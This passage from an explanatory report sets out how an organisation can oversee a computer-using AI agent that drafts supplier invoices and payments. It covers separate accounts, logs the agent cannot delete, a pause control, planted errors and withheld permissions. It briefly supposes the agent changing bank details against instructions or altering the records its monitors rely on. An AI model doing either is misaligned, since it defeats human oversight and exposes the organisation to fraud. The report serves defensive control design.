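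The small company can leave out the run-time alarm, the live dashboard, the second model that checks clicks and the 40-minute alert deadline. It still needs a separate account for the agent, records stored where the agent can't delete them, a way to pause the agent, and a comparison with suppliers' statements. It should also plant a few errors in the drafts, because the owner may stop reading them carefully. Five or ten planted errors are too few to establish a low miss rate, but they can show that a check doesn't work at all.

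The company may not need an agent. The cyber agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, such as eliminating low-value processes. If most of the company's suppliers can send electronic invoices that the accounting program imports directly, a fixed import can fail in fewer ways than an agent that reads a screen.

### When to withhold a permission

Monitoring is a poor substitute for withholding a permission if the first mistake could cost more than the organisation will accept, if nobody could recognise the mistake in time to undo it, or if the permission would let the agent alter the records its monitors rely on. Releasing payments meets the first condition, and changing bank details meets the other two. The case for withholding a permission is stronger when the volume of work is low, because a person can do the task cheaply.

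Assaraf found that requiring approval for every action on live systems, even routine reading, made agents nearly useless during incidents. He recommends automatic read access within an approved scope, tighter checks for reversible changes and human approval for irreversible ones. The accounts specification follows the same pattern but is stricter about payments, because the two people who already release them each evening would gain little from an agent's help.

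IMDA's framework describes one company, Terminal 3, that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, including the payments. Terminal 3 sells data-protection technology, and the description is its own. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Protected hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank account numbers. This arrangement would be hard to copy with a computer-using agent, because it sees whatever the accounting program displays.

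A computer-using agent can also click any button that its account can use, so it can still change bank details even if it's instructed not to. The accounting program has to refuse the change. Some programs have a single permission for editing suppliers' addresses and bank accounts. In that case, the department should withhold the permission and have the clerk change the addresses too.
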